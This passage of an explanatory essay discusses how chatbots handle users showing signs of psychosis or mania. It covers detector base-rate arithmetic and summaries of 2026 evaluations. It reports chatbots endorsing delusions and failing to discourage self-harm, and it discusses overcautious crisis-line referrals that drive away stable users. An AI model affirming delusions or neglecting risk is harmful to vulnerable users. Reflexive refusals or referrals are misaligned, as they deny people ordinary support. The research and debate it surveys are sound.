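Imagine a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have these signs. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged users who are true cases is:

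*(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))*

With these invented figures, that is 0.00063 ÷ (0.00063 + 0.009993), or about 6%. The table gives the numbers for a million users, along with those for a detector that makes a tenth as many false alarms:

| Per million weekly users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 630 | 630 |
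| True cases missed | 70 | 70 |
| Other users flagged | 9,993 | 999 |
| Flagged users who are true cases | 6% | 39% |

A psychiatrist could use the first detector with far more confidence, because she sees people whom a relative or another doctor is already worried about, whereas a chatbot company would be screening everyone. If half the people sent to her clinic had psychosis or mania, about 99% of those the detector flagged would be true cases.

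False alarms also build up over time. If the first detector's mistakes were independent from week to week, it would wrongly flag about 41% of unaffected users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably keep flagging the same people, such as novelists, the very religious and the recently bereaved. The base rate is uncertain too, because OpenAI estimated it from what people typed rather than from examinations.

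If the company locks every flagged account for two weeks, the first detector would lead it to lock out about 16 unaffected people for each affected one. The policy would then do more good than harm only if it helped each affected person it locked out at least 16 times as much as it hurt each person flagged by mistake. With the better detector, the ratio falls to about 1.6. A company could defend that more easily, but the policy would still do nothing for the 70 affected people the detector missed.

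A chatbot can respond mildly without anyone having to decide who is ill. It can decline to confirm tampering when there is no evidence of it, whoever is asking, and can urge anyone who has stopped epilepsy medicine to ring a doctor. This reaches the 70 people the detector misses, as well as users who are simply mistaken about their tablets, with very little inconvenience to everyone else.

It can still go wrong, because some frightened people are right to be afraid. A woman who says her husband is tracking her phone may need help quickly, and a chatbot that treats her fear as a symptom could leave her in danger. The safest suggestion is one that makes sense whether or not he is, such as having someone she trusts check the phone. Stronger steps become easier to justify when the user's own words make danger likely. If someone writes that he is about to kill himself, the base rate for the whole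 population no longer applies, and giving him a crisis line does little harm if he didn't mean it.

### How models respond in tests

Giving everyone a mild response only helps if models do it reliably, and in 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether they do. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations. They took 589 excerpts, of about 20 messages each, from the logs of 18 of the 19 people in the earlier study of delusional spirals. They gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which another model then scored. One category covered four delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. Another covered discouraging self-harm or violence:

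| Who wrote the replies | Delusional behaviours | Discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely showed the delusional behaviours, but it also hardly ever discouraged harm. A developer who measured only agreement with delusions would miss this. Delusional behaviours were much more common in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1%, and in a version of Grok 4.20, at about 70%.

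The original chatbots look worst partly because the researchers picked excerpts in which those chatbots had behaved badly. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. Moore and colleagues add that their test may underestimate the problem in some products, because it left out the hidden instructions and memory of earlier conversations that deployed chatbots may have. OpenAI made the scoring model and helped fund the work, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's models differed so much from each other.

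Models did worse when the researchers gave them more of the earlier conversation. With 350 extra messages, their rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it would be after weeks of use.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, mania and depression, with six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed. A language model played each user and tried to provoke unsafe replies over up to ten turns, producing 810 conversations. Another model rated each chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more concerning behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5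 did best with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played the users and done the rating, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

The chatbot's responses were rated worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania. They were also rated poorly when users wanted the chatbot to glorify an extreme state, wanted to depend on it, or wanted permission or help to do something risky. In these conversations, the chatbot often failed by giving users what they asked for. But the ratings don't independently prove that these users were worse off, because the researchers had decided in advance, on clinical grounds, that validating such users' beliefs was concerning. Someone who thinks a person's interest is whatever that person prefers would dispute the rating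 scale.

The same study gives some support for intervening early and mildly. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, then let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's ratings were about 0.4 points lower than without the change, a small but lasting improvement. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, cautions that the audit was a stress test and does not show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

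In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, each deluded user had a counterpart with the same distress and no delusion. All six models confirmed delusions in fewer than 6% of replies to the counterparts. With deluded users, Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of replies, the third-best result of the six. The weaker models nearly always recognised the distress when the researchers asked them to assess it, with or without a delusion, so overlooking it does not explain their failures. Yet after users began to talk of self-harm or violence, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed them towards help at least once in 66% of conversations without delusions and in only 22% of those with them.

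The weaker models confirmed delusions less often when told to assess whether the user was deluded and then plan a suitable reply. But Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that did contain them. Both are far worse than the invented detector. The simulations also left out persecutory delusions, so they don't show how any of these models would answer a man who suspects his pharmacist.

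In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion. 404 Media reports that the safer models grew more cautious as the conversation went on, so long conversations don't have to make a chatbot worse. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure, and that developers should now have to match the safer models. That is a reasonable demand about how models reply, but none of these tests followed real users to see whether the better replies kept them healthy.

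### The case against intervening

A person with schizophrenia who has been stable for years may still hear voices and want to talk about them in the evening. If the chatbot refers him to a crisis line every time he mentions a voice, he will stop talking about the voices and may lose the only listener that did not seem alarmed. Sending him to a professional may achieve little where there are none. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. The campaigners who wanted GPT-4o back made a similar complaint.

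Careful replies can also be cold. Aquilina and colleagues scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71 and GPT-5.5 at only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions, although both almost always avoided confirming delusions. A chatbot can evidently refuse to agree with someone without dismissing their feelings. Coldness is therefore a reason to improve the replies rather than go back to agreement.

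Detection raises a further objection because a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users who may be ill. The company then holds a list of people it suspects of psychosis, most of them wrongly, and an employer, an insurer or a spouse's divorce lawyer might want to see it. In August 2025, OpenAI said that staff could review conversations in which users planned to hurt others and could refer imminent threats to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. People who expect to be reported may hide their thoughts from the chatbot, as some patients do from doctors who could detain them. The objection is much weaker for a chatbot that only declines to agree, since that requires no list.

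Critics also doubt that companies act out of care. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward longer use even when a person would be better off with less. Lawsuits encourage caution instead, but a company that has just been sued may send anyone who mentions despair to a helpline mainly to protect itself, and describe this as concern for well-being. Outsiders would find it hard to tell self-protection from care, and a company can change its model at any time. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the same access point to a model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A company could address some of this suspicion by publishing its false-alarm rates and letting someone independent hear complaints.

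Users could also decide how much guidance they get. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with him or challenges him, and he could overrule it when it pushed back. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish guidance a person has authorised from goals someone else imposes on him. An optional mode suits a user who wants an honest opinion of his business plan. It would help the man with the tablets less, because he might switch it on in March and off again in May, unless he had agreed while well that someone else could keep it on.
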